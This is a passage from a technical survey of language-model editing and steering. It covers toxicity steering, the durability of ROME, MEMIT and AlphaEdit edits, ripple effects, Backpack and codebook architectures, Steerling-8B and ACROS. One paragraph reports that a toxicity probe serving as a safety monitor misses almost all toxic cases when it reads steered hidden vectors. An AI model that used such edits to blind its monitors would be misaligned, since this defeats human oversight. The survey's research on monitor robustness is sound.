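| MiMiC (1.25) | 0.018 | 7.66 | 0.266 | out of range |
| Nonlinear (β = 1) | 0.074 | 3.81 | 0.352 | |
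| Nonlinear (β = 2) | 0.037 | 4.77 | 0.303 | |
| Nonlinear (β = 3) | 0.018 | 6.86 | 0.263 | |

The nonlinear method gives lower toxicity at every perplexity where the methods can be compared, but never by more than about 0.012, and two of the gaps are 0.004 or less. Strength matters far more than the choice of method. Halving toxicity raises perplexity by about 11%, while cutting it by almost 90% doubles perplexity and makes the continuations drift away from the prompt.

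No study seems to have compared a concept bottleneck with a steered dense transformer in this way. Sun and colleagues did not steer their dense model, and Guide Labs compared Steerling-8B with a finetuned dense model at a single setting. The steering scores for Steerling-8B can't substitute for this comparison, because they concern arbitrary concepts and omit one of the three ratings in AxBench, the benchmark used for the earlier dense results.

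A practitioner could compare the bottleneck model and the finetuned Llama 3 from Sun and colleagues, since both started from the same network and were trained on the same text. Both would need retraining on data that includes toxic language. The practitioner would then set the bottleneck model's toxicity neuron to a range of values, and apply a steering vector to the dense model at a range of strengths. Both models would continue the same prompts with the same length limit, and one classifier would score the toxicity of their outputs. A third model should measure the perplexity of all the texts, because each model would give lower perplexity to text in its own style. Repetitive text can have low perplexity, so people or a language model should also rate a sample for fluency.

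The practitioner would then plot toxicity against perplexity for each model and compare the curves at the same perplexity, as in the last column of the table. The plot should include the unedited models, since they may start at different levels of toxicity. All the texts should be generated on the same type of hardware. In the Qwen experiment, 232 of 1,000 continuations from the unedited model changed when it ran on a different type of graphics card, even though the model always chose its most likely token.

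### Recognizing toxicity and discussing it

A detoxified model may still need to recognize abuse, for example to moderate comments. This depends partly on whether the detector reads the hidden vectors before or after they are edited. In the Qwen experiments, a probe trained on unedited vectors classified 14.6% of toxic cases as non-toxic. After steering with β = 2, that rose to 97.1%, and after activation addition to 99.4%. A safety monitor like this probe would therefore miss nearly all toxic cases if it read the edited vectors.

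New probes trained on the edited vectors could still identify the originally toxic cases, with 99.2% accuracy after mean matching and 100% after activation addition, compared with 86.8% before any edit. A monitor can avoid the problem by reading the hidden vector before the edit. The chatbot built by Sun and colleagues separates detection from steering by design, because its detectors and reply switches are different neurons. Setting a switch doesn't change what the detectors compute for the same token, although their paper tests detection and steering only separately.

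Harmless talk about sensitive subjects is harder to protect, since toxicity and subject matter overlap. Among the prompts for Qwen, the topic alone predicted toxicity with 71.4% accuracy, compared with 50% by chance. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* treats this as a limit on how much any method can erase without destroying content. Topicality fell from 0.387 to 0.263 at the highest steering strength, which suggests that strong steering moves a model away from the subject.

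In the only direct check, which was small, Goyal and colleagues asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B about the history of swear words and why racial slurs are harmful, while subtracting toxic features only at the tokens where they were active. They read the answers themselves and found them similar to the unedited model's, except that some offensive words were censored or altered. They consider this outcome ideal, but it would be less so for a historian or content moderator who needs the actual word. The check did not cover constant steering, which changes every token.

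Nobody has published a test of this kind for Steerling-8B, but its method of suppression gives reason to expect some harm. Its penalty on words ignores context, so suppressing a weapons concept would also make "shot" less likely in a text about photography, if the concept favours that word. The landlord example raises the same concern, because the user asks a legitimate legal question and the stated goal is to stop the model from mentioning tenancy law at all. Suppressing a self-harm concept in the same way might prevent dangerous instructions but also stop the model from telling a worried parent which warning signs to look for.

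## How long edits last and what else they change

Researchers usually test an edit right after making it, with prompts close to the one they used to make it. Once people are using the model, the edit also has to work when they ask in their own words, and it has to be consistent with the model's other answers. Later edits and further training shouldn't undo it. A method can meet one of these requirements and fail another, so it is best to test each separately.

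| Test | How to run it | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Other ways of asking | Ask in new forms, and let the model write its whole answer and decide when to stop | The new answer appears only after the original wording, or nonsense follows it |
| Facts that should change too | List what follows from the edit, check that the model knows each step, then ask the combined question | The model states the new fact but not its consequences |
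| Many further edits | Keep editing the same model, and after each batch retest earlier edits, unrelated facts and general skills | Earlier edits fade, and eventually the model breaks down |
| Further training | Finetune on unrelated text, then check both edited facts and facts from pretraining | The edited facts disappear faster |

Almost all the published evidence comes from dense transformers.

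### Letting the model finish its answer

Standard tests of factual edits use teacher forcing, which feeds the model the correct earlier tokens of the answer while it predicts each new one. Suppose the answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and each word is one token. A model that would have begun with "Albert" still receives "Wilhelm" as its next input. It may then get the other two words right and score two out of three. The tests also cut off the output at the length of the correct answer, which hides whatever the model would have written next.

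Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) removed both kinds of help in *The Mirage of Model Editing*. They edited models to correct wrong answers to questions, one edit at a time. On Llama 2 7B chat, six editing methods averaged a 38.5% success rate, compared with about 96% under the usual scoring. The next table breaks down the drop for Llama 3 8B on 3,000 questions. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it, and all figures are success rates in per cent.

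| Scoring | ROME | MEMIT | Finetuning | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual scoring | 98.5 | 96.5 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Task instructions in the prompt | 93.0 | 90.7 | 93.7 | 41.2 |
| No teacher forcing | 85.1 | 78.6 | 80.0 | 3.6 |
| A language model judges the answer | 78.3 | 70.4 | 75.1 | 0.3 |
| The model decides when to stop | 55.6 | 52.9 | 52.8 | 0.0 |

For ROME, the last change had the largest effect. Some edited models repeated the correct name over and over. Others spoiled a correct answer by adding to it, as when "April 1st" became "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". Editing may not have caused the whole drop, because a model without chat training often keeps writing after the answer even when it hasn't been edited.

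A model can also learn a fact and still fail to produce it when the request takes a new form. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) isolated this problem by finetuning two copies of Pythia-410M on invented capitals. They trained the first copy on 1,000 capitals written only as statements, such as "The capital of A is B", and the second on the same facts in five forms, including questions and commands. They then trained both copies on 1,000 new capitals, using only statements.

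Afterwards, both completed "The capital of X is" correctly for more than 99% of the new facts they were tested on. When the prompt was "- Capital of X:", a form neither had seen in training, the first copy was never right and the second was right 97.7% of the time. Training the first copy four times as long on the new facts made no difference. But when Jang and colleagues replaced its hidden vector just before the answer with the one from "The capital of X is", its accuracy rose from 0% to 96.3%. The first copy had therefore learned the facts but could not retrieve them from the new form.

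This could explain why some edits fail on new wordings, but Jang and colleagues tested finetuning, not ROME or MEMIT. A researcher could check by making the same replacement in a ROME-edited model that fails on a new wording. If the answer then appeared, the model would have stored the edit but failed to retrieve it. The problem is probably milder in models whose pretraining data included many forms of request. Qwen2.5-1.5B, for example, answered 60.3% of the list-style prompts without any help. Poor retrieval also can't explain why a model gives the right answer and then spoils it with the text that follows.

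The experiment suggests testing edits with requests that differ in their last few words. Putting 30 unrelated tokens in front of a request did not change which forms worked, but across sixteen forms, accuracy rose from 2% to 97% as the number of final words shared with the training statement went from one to four. CounterFact's paraphrases often put unrelated text in front of the prompt, which may be the easier kind of variation.

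### Consequences of a changed fact

If an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe, some of the model's other answers should change and others should stay the same. Cohen, Biran and colleagues call the required changes ripple effects in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023). Their benchmark, RippleEdits, contains 5,000 edits and tests them in six ways.

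| Criterion | Example question | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Who is Nicholas Carminowe's sibling? | Prince |
| Composition with a fact about the new object | What do Prince's siblings do for a living? | Now includes Carminowe's profession |
| Composition through another subject | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Now includes Carminowe |
| Subject alias | Who are the siblings of Prince Roger Nelson? | Now includes Carminowe |
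| Preservation | Who else is Prince's sibling? | Still includes Tyka Nelson |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | No change |

Cohen and colleagues tested three editing methods on five models. The methods could change the fact itself but did poorly on most of the six criteria. Larger models handled ripple effects better, and edits to frequently mentioned subjects led to more logical errors. Stating the new fact in the prompt, without changing any weights, worked best. *ChainEdit* (2025) describes logical generalization as the hardest of the six criteria.

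RippleEdits scores can mislead because the benchmark counts only edits that pass an initial check. When Park and Jo ran it on 100 edits, between 18 and 99 passed, depending on the model and method. A weak editor's scores may therefore cover only its few successes. A fair comparison of two editors would use only the edits that passed under both.

*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested longer chains of reasoning. If an edit makes Rishi Sunak the British prime minister instead of Boris Johnson, the answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" should change too. The table gives results for GPT-J in per cent. A multi-hop question counts as correct if the model correctly answers any of its three phrasings.

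| Editor | Edited facts recalled | Every fact in the chain recalled | Multi-hop question | With reasoning written out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 100.0 | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| MEND | 73.2 | 60.4 | 8.0 | 11.7 |
| ROME | 88.3 | 84.6 | 7.4 | 19.9 |
| MEMIT | 96.2 | 91.3 | 7.0 | 11.8 |

If the ROME-edited model could use edited facts as well as old ones, we would expect it to answer about 34% of the questions (84.6% of 40.5%), but it answered 7.4%. The unedited model may have had some advantage, since its training text could have stated a few of the combined facts outright.

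One MQuAKE example suggests a reason for the failures. The edits make James Watt, who worked at the University of Glasgow, the creator of the film *WALL-E*, and move that university's headquarters to Beijing. The question is which city the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters in. ROME ties the headquarters edit to the key that the model computes when it processes the name "University of Glasgow", but the question doesn't contain that name, so the model may never compute a similar key while working out the answer. When the model writes out its reasoning, the name can appear in the text, which may be why ROME's score rose to 19.9%.

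*On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) has a design that could test this explanation, because it separates 240 questions that need the edited fact in the first step from 359 that need it in the second, and also includes questions about each step alone. Zhong and colleagues avoid the problem with MeLLo, which keeps the edits in an external memory. The model splits a question into steps and checks each tentative answer against the stored edits. MeLLo did far better than the methods that change weights.

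### Many edits in a row

MEMIT can write thousands of facts at once, but corrections usually arrive over time. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) finds that a model edited repeatedly first loses earlier edits and other facts gradually, then suddenly breaks down. With MEMIT, the breakdown began after about 1,400 edits. MEMIT also lost just over a third as many earlier edits as ROME. The edit that broke the MEMIT model did no such harm when it was applied first, which suggests that the damage had accumulated rather than come from one bad edit.

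The results look worse when models have to generate their own answers. Yang and colleagues made 1,000 sequential edits to each of three models. Afterwards, ROME and MEMIT succeeded on at most 0.2% of the edited questions, and their locality scores were below 3%. GRACE had perfect locality, but its edits worked at most 2.2% of the time. Finetuning kept 23% to 53% of its edits, with locality of 0.4% to 20%.

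MEMIT worked best when it made all 1,000 edits together, and did much worse with smaller batches. Even so, no method reached 30% in the batch experiments with 1,000 edits. In a smaller test, Yang and colleagues gave MEMIT five batches of 20 questions and retested the first batch after each one. The success rate on the first batch started high and fell sharply as MEMIT edited in later batches.

### Editing along unused directions

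*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) tries to prevent this damage by confining each update to directions largely absent from the keys of existing knowledge. As in MEMIT, a matrix K₀ holds the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia. The eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ are directions in key space, and each eigenvalue is the sum of the keys' squared components along that direction. An eigenvalue near zero means that the keys have almost no component there.

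AlphaEdit keeps the eigenvectors with eigenvalues of at most 0.01 and puts them in the columns of a matrix U. The matrix P = UUᵀ then removes everything outside those directions. For any change Δ,

(W + ΔP)K₀ ≈ WK₀

so the layer's output for the old keys stays almost the same. It would stay exactly the same if the eigenvalues were zero.

Suppose a layer has three neurons and its old keys are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), so only the third direction is unused. An edit needs to raise the layer's second output by 2 for the new key (1, 1, 1). Adding (0, 0, 2) to the second row of W does this without affecting the old keys. If the new key were (1, 1, 0.1), the edit would have to add (0, 0, 20). AlphaEdit penalizes large changes, so it would raise the output by 1 in the first case and only 0.02 in the second. A subject whose key has little weight in the unused directions is therefore hard to edit.

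The full update is

ΔP = RK₁ᵀP(K_pK_pᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

where K₁ holds the new keys, R the gaps between wanted and current outputs, and K_p the keys of earlier edits. The projection protects only the knowledge sampled in K₀. Earlier edits get weaker protection, from a penalty that discourages changes to their outputs. All edits also have to share the same unused directions, so we would expect the method to run out of room eventually.

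The next table gives efficacy on CounterFact in per cent, where chance is about 50. The columns for 2,000 edits come from Fang and colleagues, who edited in batches of 100. The last two columns come from *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026).

| Model | ROME, 2,000 | MEMIT, 2,000 | AlphaEdit, 2,000 | AlphaEdit, 5,000 | AlphaEdit, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 64.4 | 65.7 | 98.9 | 49.0 | 69.4 |
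| GPT-J | 57.5 | 98.6 | 99.8 | 48.3 | 97.8 |
| GPT-2 XL | 54.6 | 94.7 | 99.5 | 49.2 | 48.5 |

AlphaEdit's advantage after 2,000 edits was largest on Llama 3. Its performance on six general language tasks also held steady through 3,000 edits, while the other methods' scores had fallen towards zero by 2,000. But locality on Llama 3 dropped from 89.5% to 67.9%. AlphaEdit's projection can't guarantee that an edit will leave a neighbouring fact unchanged if that fact's key lies partly in the unused directions.

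Suresh and Hariharan matched the efficacy figures for 2,000 edits to within half a point. In their tests, GPT-J fell to chance at 5,000 edits but scored 97.8% at 10,000. They leave open whether this recovery is real. GPT-J's general language scores declined only gradually, so the measurement at 5,000 edits may be wrong. Llama 3 8B provides better evidence of a limit. After 10,000 edits, its score fell from about 0.6 to near 0.1 on MMLU and from above 0.8 to below 0.1 on BoolQ.

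AlphaEdit also worked on Qwen2.5-3B, with an efficacy of 99.8%, but reached only 45.3% on Gemma 2 2B. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that an extra normalization step after Gemma's MLP rescales the update. They also count Phi-3 as a failure, at 48.9%. However, the unedited Phi-3 already preferred the false answer in 46.4% of cases, compared with 8% to 22% for the other unedited models, so the test may not have worked for Phi-3.

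More seriously, the edited models wrote incoherent text even when their efficacy was near 100%. Suresh and Hariharan replaced a text-generation function that seemed faulty. This appeared to fix the output of the unedited models but not of the edited ones, and they could not tell whether the editing method or the remaining code was responsible. Fang and colleagues had reported fluent text, so an independent test of free generation would be valuable.

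### Training an edited model further

Developers often finetune a model for a new task after correcting its facts. Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, compared 50 edited facts with 100 facts that GPT-2 XL had learned in pretraining. They finetuned the model on web text, film reviews, instructions and unrelated facts. After editing, the model retained about 80% of the pretrained facts, and finetuning hardly changed this. The model generally lost more of the edited facts during finetuning. ROME and MEMIT edits were the most fragile on three of the four tasks, but ROME edits lasted best when the finetuning data had the same format as the edits.

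A larger study, *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (Cheng, Youssef and colleagues, 2025), tested 254 combinations of model, editor and training method. The table shows the percentage efficacy of 1,000 zsRE edits before and after finetuning on commonsense questions.

| Model | Editor | Before | After LoRA | After full finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 99.1 | 84.5 | 98.7 |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 99.3 | 84.7 | 99.0 |
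| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 77.9 | 43.5 | 81.2 |
| GPT-2 XL | AlphaEdit | 93.1 | 54.5 | 24.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | MEMIT | 51.4 | 46.5 | 10.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | AlphaEdit | 93.2 | 50.5 | 24.4 |

AlphaEdit's edits lose more than MEMIT's, and Cheng and colleagues conclude that they are easier to remove. On Llama 2, however, AlphaEdit's edits start with a much higher score and still end with a slightly higher one. The 24.7% for GPT-2 XL is close to the 22% that the unedited model scored on zsRE in the original ROME tests, so few of those edits can have survived.

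One proposed reason for AlphaEdit's larger losses is that finetuning can freely overwrite directions that ordinary text doesn't use. This is plausible for LoRA, which usually starts from a random matrix that has components in those directions. It is less convincing for full finetuning, because plain gradient descent changes a matrix only along the keys that the training text produces. Changes in other layers could instead cause the losses by altering the subject's key or how the model uses the layer's output.

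An average score can also hide changes to individual edits. After 10,000 AlphaEdit edits to GPT-J on CounterFact, full finetuning lowered efficacy by only 3 points, but 18% of the edits that had worked stopped working. Other edits began to work, which made up for most of the loss. A lost edit doesn't always bring back the old answer. One edit changed an artist's place of work from Paris to Philadelphia, and after finetuning the model output London.

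The two studies disagree about whether freezing the edited layers protects the edits. When Wen and Zhang trained only the layers above the 40th of GPT-2 XL's 48, edited facts survived as well as pretrained ones. Cheng and colleagues report that freezing made edits less durable in Llama 2. After 1,000 AlphaEdit edits, efficacy was 60.3% when they trained only the unedited layers and 90.55% when they trained all of them. However, their main results list 90.55% for GPT-2 XL, and between 49% and 57% for Llama 2 after training all layers. If the comparison used the GPT-2 XL figure by mistake, freezing the edited layers slightly helped Llama 2 too.

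### Why Backpack edits should add up

A Backpack's structure allows a stronger prediction about repeated edits. Hewitt and colleagues point out that after training, a lookup table can replace the shared network that computes the senses. Suppose an editor stores each sense separately in this table and adds a correction d(x)_ℓ to sense ℓ of token x, with d(x)_ℓ = 0 for every unedited sense.

The contextualization weights stay the same, so in a given context the logit of a word w changes by

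Σ_j Σ_ℓ α_ℓij (e_w · d(x_j)_ℓ)

This extends the effect of scaling a single sense to any number of corrections. Each correction has its own term, so the total effect is exactly the sum of what each edit would do alone, and the order of the edits doesn't matter. Edits to words that are absent from the context contribute nothing, however many there are.

Suppose one edit links "MacBook" to HP and another links "Brady" to the Colts. In a sentence with both words, the first edit might add 2 to the logit of "HP" and 0.3 to that of "Colts", while the second adds −0.1 and 1.5. The totals are then 1.9 for "HP" and 1.8 for "Colts". These two edits can interfere only in contexts that contain both words. ROME's edits aren't limited this way, because each can affect any token with a similar key.

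The sum is exact only for logits in a fixed context. Probabilities don't add, because softmax rescales them, and the context changes whenever the model writes something different.

### Where the guarantee stops

Edits to the same word share its 16 senses. If "Japan" appears once in a question, those edits change the output vector by a weighted sum of 16 corrections. An editor therefore can't choose the changes for 17 questions about Japan independently, because 17 lists of 16 weights are always linearly dependent. Interference probably starts with far fewer questions. Questions about Japan's capital and currency may give its senses similar weights, and an edit to the capital would then also raise the new city's score on the currency question.

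Many names also consist of several tokens, and a correction to one token applies to every word that contains it. Correcting the "aur" in "Nauru" will also affect "Minotaur" if the tokenizer splits that word into pieces that include "aur". Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that small pieces of words are hard to interpret even in English, and expect languages with richer word forms to be more difficult.

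A Backpack edit also can't make the model infer anything new within a single prediction. After the MacBook edit, the word "MacBook" in the question "Who runs the company that makes the MacBook?" makes "HP" a more likely answer, but not the name of HP's chief executive. Only the model's transformer could make that connection, and it doesn't take the edited sense as input, so the editor would have to add the executive's name separately. If the model first writes "HP", that word's own senses can help with the next step, much as written reasoning helped the ROME-edited model. In a dense transformer, later layers could in principle use an edited fact to infer another, though the MQuAKE results suggest that they rarely do.

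Continued training would probably affect a Backpack's edits unevenly. If the senses are stored in a separate table, a word's senses get no gradient from text that doesn't contain the word, so the correction to a rare word could stay intact. But the same training can change the correction's effect by changing the contextualization weights and the output embeddings. If a shared network still computes the senses, training on any text can shift them all.

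Other editable architectures have weaker guarantees. In a codebook model, later layers process the codes non-linearly, so edits to two codes can interact. In a concept bottleneck, changes to the weights between concept neurons and words add exactly in the logits, but a concept can be active in any text, so these edits would overlap more often than edits to different words in a Backpack.

Nobody seems to have tested long sequences of edits, or continued training after an edit, on any of these three architectures. Hewitt and colleagues say they did not consider finetuning Backpacks on other tasks. The closest evidence comes from the 2024 experiments with canonical examples, which trained a Backpack on up to 1,053 examples together and sometimes hurt its performance on hard negatives. Those experiments included no later edits or training, so the case that edits last in these architectures rests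 on their structure.

Changes made only while a model runs, such as steering, are reversible and don't cause damage to build up in the weights. However, whoever runs the model has to apply them every time, because the weights don't include them. Finetuning can't erase a steering vector stored in a separate file, but it can change the hidden states that the vector acts on, so the editor should test the vector again afterward.

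## What an editable architecture costs

Senses, codes and concept neurons take up parameters or limit what a model's layers can pass on, so a model built for editing usually predicts text less well than a dense transformer. Researchers measure the difference by comparing the two models' perplexity, and the result depends on whether the models have the same number of parameters, the same depth or the same training compute.

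### Extra parameters for the same perplexity

The 2023 Backpack needed 170 million parameters to match a 124-million-parameter transformer. Hewitt and colleagues describe the extra 37% as a tax for the interface. Nearly all the extra parameters are for the senses, because the transformer that computes the contextualization weights is the same size and depth as the baseline. The comparison therefore shows how well a transformer can predict when it only sets the weights on fixed vectors. On web text, the Backpack had a perplexity of 20.1, against 20.2 for the baseline.

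The Backpack was worse at grammar than the transformer, a difference that perplexity doesn't show. On BLiMP, which tests whether a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a similar ungrammatical one, the Backpack scored 76.3% and the transformer 81.9%. In two smaller pairs of models, the transformer led by 2.2 and 4.2 points, so the gap grew with size. The Backpacks did better on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can use distant context to predict a word. Perhaps adding up contributions from individual words works better for following the topic of a passage than the structure of a sentence.

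A Backpack with fewer senses per word has fewer parameters and gives an editor fewer vectors to inspect, but it predicts text much less well. In shorter training runs with a middle-sized Backpack, perplexity was 38.6 with one sense per word, 29.3 with four, 26.0 with 16 and 24.1 with 64.

### The same parameters with fewer layers

Skianis and colleagues compared models with about 70 million parameters each. Their transformer had 14 layers, while their Backpacks had eight and used the remaining parameters for senses. After the same training on Wikipedia articles, the original Backpack had an average loss per token 0.15 higher than the transformer's, and the differential Backpack, which has signed weights, had a loss 0.11 higher than the transformer's.

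To find the cause of this gap, they trained a ladder of Backpacks that differ only in how they combine the senses.

| Model | How it combines the senses | Perplexity | Gap to 14-layer transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 14 layers | no senses | 21.09 | |
| Transformer, 8 layers | no senses | 23.38 | 2.29 |
| One-hot | each sense comes from a single position | 31.58 | 10.49 |
| Softmax (original Backpack) | weights of zero or more | 24.60 | 3.51 |
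| Differential | one softmax minus a multiple of another | 23.52 | 2.43 |
| Cog Attention | one softmax, with a sign on each weight | 24.72 | 3.63 |
| Unconstrained | any real numbers as weights | 26.67 | 5.58 |
| Softmax + MLP | softmax, then a non-linear step | 23.97 | 2.88 |
| Differential + MLP | differential, then a non-linear step | 23.09 | 2.00 |

Loosening the constraints on the weights doesn't always help. Unconstrained weights did worse than softmax weights, probably because the softmax constraint makes training easier. Cog Attention also allows negative weights but gained nothing from them, so the benefit seems to depend on how the differential Backpack produces negative weights.

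The last two rows show how much the linear readout raises perplexity. The models in these rows pass the summed senses through an MLP before computing the logits, so the separate contributions of the senses no longer add up to the prediction. The error in this sum rises from less than a millionth to about two-thirds. Perplexity falls by 0.43 for the differential Backpack and by 0.63 for the original Backpack, which in both cases is 18% of the model's gap to the transformer.

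Skianis and colleagues attribute the other 82% to depth. The senses take up about as many parameters as six transformer layers. An ordinary eight-layer transformer, which lacks those six layers, has a perplexity of 23.38, only 0.14 better than the differential Backpack. That difference could be noise, because they trained the eight-layer transformer only once, and perplexity varied by about 0.12 between runs of the original Backpack.

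This conclusion has weaker support for the original Backpack, which is still 1.22 behind the eight-layer transformer. Depth accounts for about two-thirds of its gap, and the rest must come from the way it combines senses. The 18% is also a minimum estimate of how much linearity hurts performance, because the added MLP can use only the summed senses, and a different non-linear design might gain more.

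Short training may have made the original Backpack look worse than it is. In 2023, it matched a transformer of equal depth after training on 52 billion tokens, about 40 times as many as in the ladder experiment. Hewitt and colleagues also found that Backpacks take longer than transformers to converge.

The gap narrows slightly in larger models, though these were trained on different data from the smaller ones. At 350 million parameters, the Backpacks have 18 layers and the transformer has 24. On web text, the original Backpack had a perplexity of 20.48, the differential one 19.96 and the transformer 18.02. The Backpacks' losses were therefore 0.13 and 0.10 higher than the transformer's. Signed weights also slow training. Compared with a transformer of equal size, the differential Backpack trained 22% more slowly at 70 million parameters and 15% more slowly at 350 million, while the original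 Backpack trained 7% and 4% more slowly.

### Codebooks and lost information

A codebook discards most of the information in the activation it replaces, so it has a large effect on quality. Tamkin and colleagues finetuned models with and without codebooks on the same Wikipedia text. Perplexity in this table is the exponential of the loss they reported.

| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Next token correct |
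|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 410M | 2.41 | 11.1 | 50.5% |
| Dense, 160M | 2.72 | 15.2 | 46.8% |
| 410M, 8 codes per attention head | 2.74 | 15.5 | 46.7% |
| 410M, 64 codes per attention head | 2.55 | 12.8 | 48.4% |
| 410M, 100 codes per MLP | 3.03 | 20.7 | 42.5% |
| 410M, 16 groups of 64 codes per MLP | 2.57 | 13.1 | 48.5% |

With eight codes per head, the 410-million-parameter model predicts about as well as a dense model with 160 million parameters. Tamkin and colleagues steered this eight-code model towards topics such as football.

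Allowing 64 codes per head recovers more than half of the lost quality, but it would probably make the model harder to steer. Replacing one of 64 codes changes a head's output less than replacing one of eight, and an editor would have to read eight times as many codes to understand a prediction. Tamkin and colleagues did not repeat the topic experiment with 64 codes, so we don't know how much harder the model would be to steer.

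The extra loss of 0.33 is about twice the original Backpack's 0.15, but the ratio is only a rough guide because the models split text into tokens differently and had different training. Codebooks have a practical advantage because developers can add them by finetuning an existing model instead of training a new one from scratch.

### Steerling-8B against other models

The largest editable model discussed here is Steerling-8B, the diffusion model with a concept bottleneck. Its developers made all the measurements of it. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the February release post, reported performance within range of models trained on 2 to 7 times as much data. In June, Madsen and colleagues compared it with six open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much compute, taking those models' scores from published reports. The last column below is calculated from Madsen and colleagues' figures.

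| Model | Training compute | Average of seven tests | GSM8K (school mathematics) | Average of the other six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1× | 51.6 | 44.4 | 52.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | about 2× | 48.2 | 13.1 | 54.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2× | 49.3 | 17.4 | 54.6 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2× | 61.8 | 70.3 | 60.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4× | 67.3 | 67.5 | 67.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5× | 60.4 | 46.4 | 62.8 |
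| Llama 3 8B | about 16× | 60.0 | 48.7 | 61.9 |

Madsen and colleagues say that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of these models on average and beats those with comparable training budgets. It does beat Llama 2 and DeepSeek, but LLaDA scored ten points higher than Steerling-8B with a similar amount of compute. LLaDA is also the closest match in design, since both are diffusion language models, though LLaDA has no concept bottleneck.

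Steerling-8B's lead over Llama 2 and DeepSeek comes entirely from GSM8K, since both score higher on the average of the other six tests. Its GSM8K score rose from 14.0 to 44.4 during a late phase of training with more mathematics and code, so the lead is due more to training data than to architecture. Differences in data affect every row of the table, so we can't use it to isolate how much the concept bottleneck lowers scores.

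### Does the cost grow with scale?

Madsen and colleagues also ran a better-controlled experiment, in which they trained otherwise similar models with and without the concept module. They did this for both diffusion models and ordinary models that predict the next token. For each of four compute budgets, they trained models of several sizes, fitted a curve to the results and took the lowest loss on it. They then fitted a power law to the four lowest losses, where C is compute and a and b are constants:

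lowest loss = a × C^(−b)

A larger b means loss falls faster as compute grows. With concepts, b rose from 0.060 to 0.070 for next-token models and from 0.053 to 0.072 for diffusion models. Madsen and colleagues conclude that the concept module adds a small overhead that stays fixed as scale grows.

Taken literally, these exponents mean that the gap between models with and without concepts shrinks as models grow, and that models with concepts would eventually overtake those without. Madsen and colleagues attribute the faster improvement to the concept library, which is the same size in every model. The concept module takes up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest model and 4% in Steerling-8B, so it holds back the smallest models most. This makes it hard to extrapolate the gap to larger models.

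The experiment also covers a narrower range than the "three orders of magnitude" of compute that Madsen and colleagues describe. The largest budget was 17 times the smallest for models without concepts and 31 times for models with them. Steerling-8B used about 250 times as much compute as the largest of these budgets, and there is no matching model without a concept module to compare it with at that size.

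Extrapolating from the small models gave a predicted loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, close to the actual 2.72. The prediction is useful for planning a training run, but it doesn't measure how much concepts raise the loss. Its error of 0.11 is as large as the difference in loss between the 70-million-parameter differential Backpack and its transformer, so it is too imprecise to rule out an effect of that size. Within the range tested, the experiment is reasonable evidence that the effect doesn't grow.

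The residual helps keep the performance loss small. Without it, a smaller trial model's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage, fell from about 36% to 31%, where guessing gives 25%. The design also required an automatic annotator to first label more than a trillion tokens with concepts, work that isn't reflected in any loss figure.

### Converting a finished model into a Backpack

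Developers could avoid most of these drawbacks by adding the interface to a good model after training. Cruz and Aji tried this by converting SmolLM2-360M into a Backpack with 32 senses per token, but its predictions became far worse. In the converted model, the original layers only compute the weights on the new senses, and the weighted sum of senses replaces the final hidden vector. The last row shows their alternative, ACROS, which keeps the final hidden vector.

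| Model | Perplexity | Facts completed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.1 | 31.6% |
| Converted, then trained on more text | 356.9 | 7.0% |
| Converted, then trained to imitate the original | 196.3 | 4.2% |
| The same, with the original layers frozen | 236.9 | 12.5% |
| ACROS | 25.09 | 31.8% |

The original weights never changed in the version with frozen layers, so damage to them can't explain the failure. The problem must come from the new way of producing the output. With eight senses instead of 32, the frozen version had a perplexity of 826.

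Cruz and Aji suggest that a few senses can't represent everything in the original hidden vectors. They found that in 10,000 final hidden vectors, each with 960 numbers, the best 32 directions captured 84.9% of the variation, and it took 287 to capture 95%. They acknowledge that this isn't a proof, because every token has its own senses. Different predictions draw on different sense vectors, so together they can cover far more than 32 directions even if each prediction uses only a few. Backpacks trained from scratch also predict well with only 16 senses.

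The division of work between the two parts may be a bigger obstacle. Given the prompt "The Space Needle is located in the city of", the original layers may already have put "Seattle" into the final hidden vector. The converted model can use that vector only to decide how much weight each sense gets, so "Seattle" has to come from a sense of "Needle" or another token in the prompt. A Backpack trained from scratch learns to store such associations in its senses, but the converted model has to move them there from the original layers.

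### Adding senses beside the model

In May 2026, Cruz and Aji introduced ACROS (Architecture-agnostic Residual Induction of Sense Representations), which adds sense vectors to a frozen model. A new network computes 32 senses for each token from its embedding, and a new attention layer uses the frozen model's hidden vectors to weight each sense. The weighted sum is multiplied by a learned gate g and added to the model's final hidden vector. Training changes only the new network, the attention layer and g, which starts at zero. The loss rewards correct predictions and agreement with the original model, with a small penalty when a token's senses point in similar directions.

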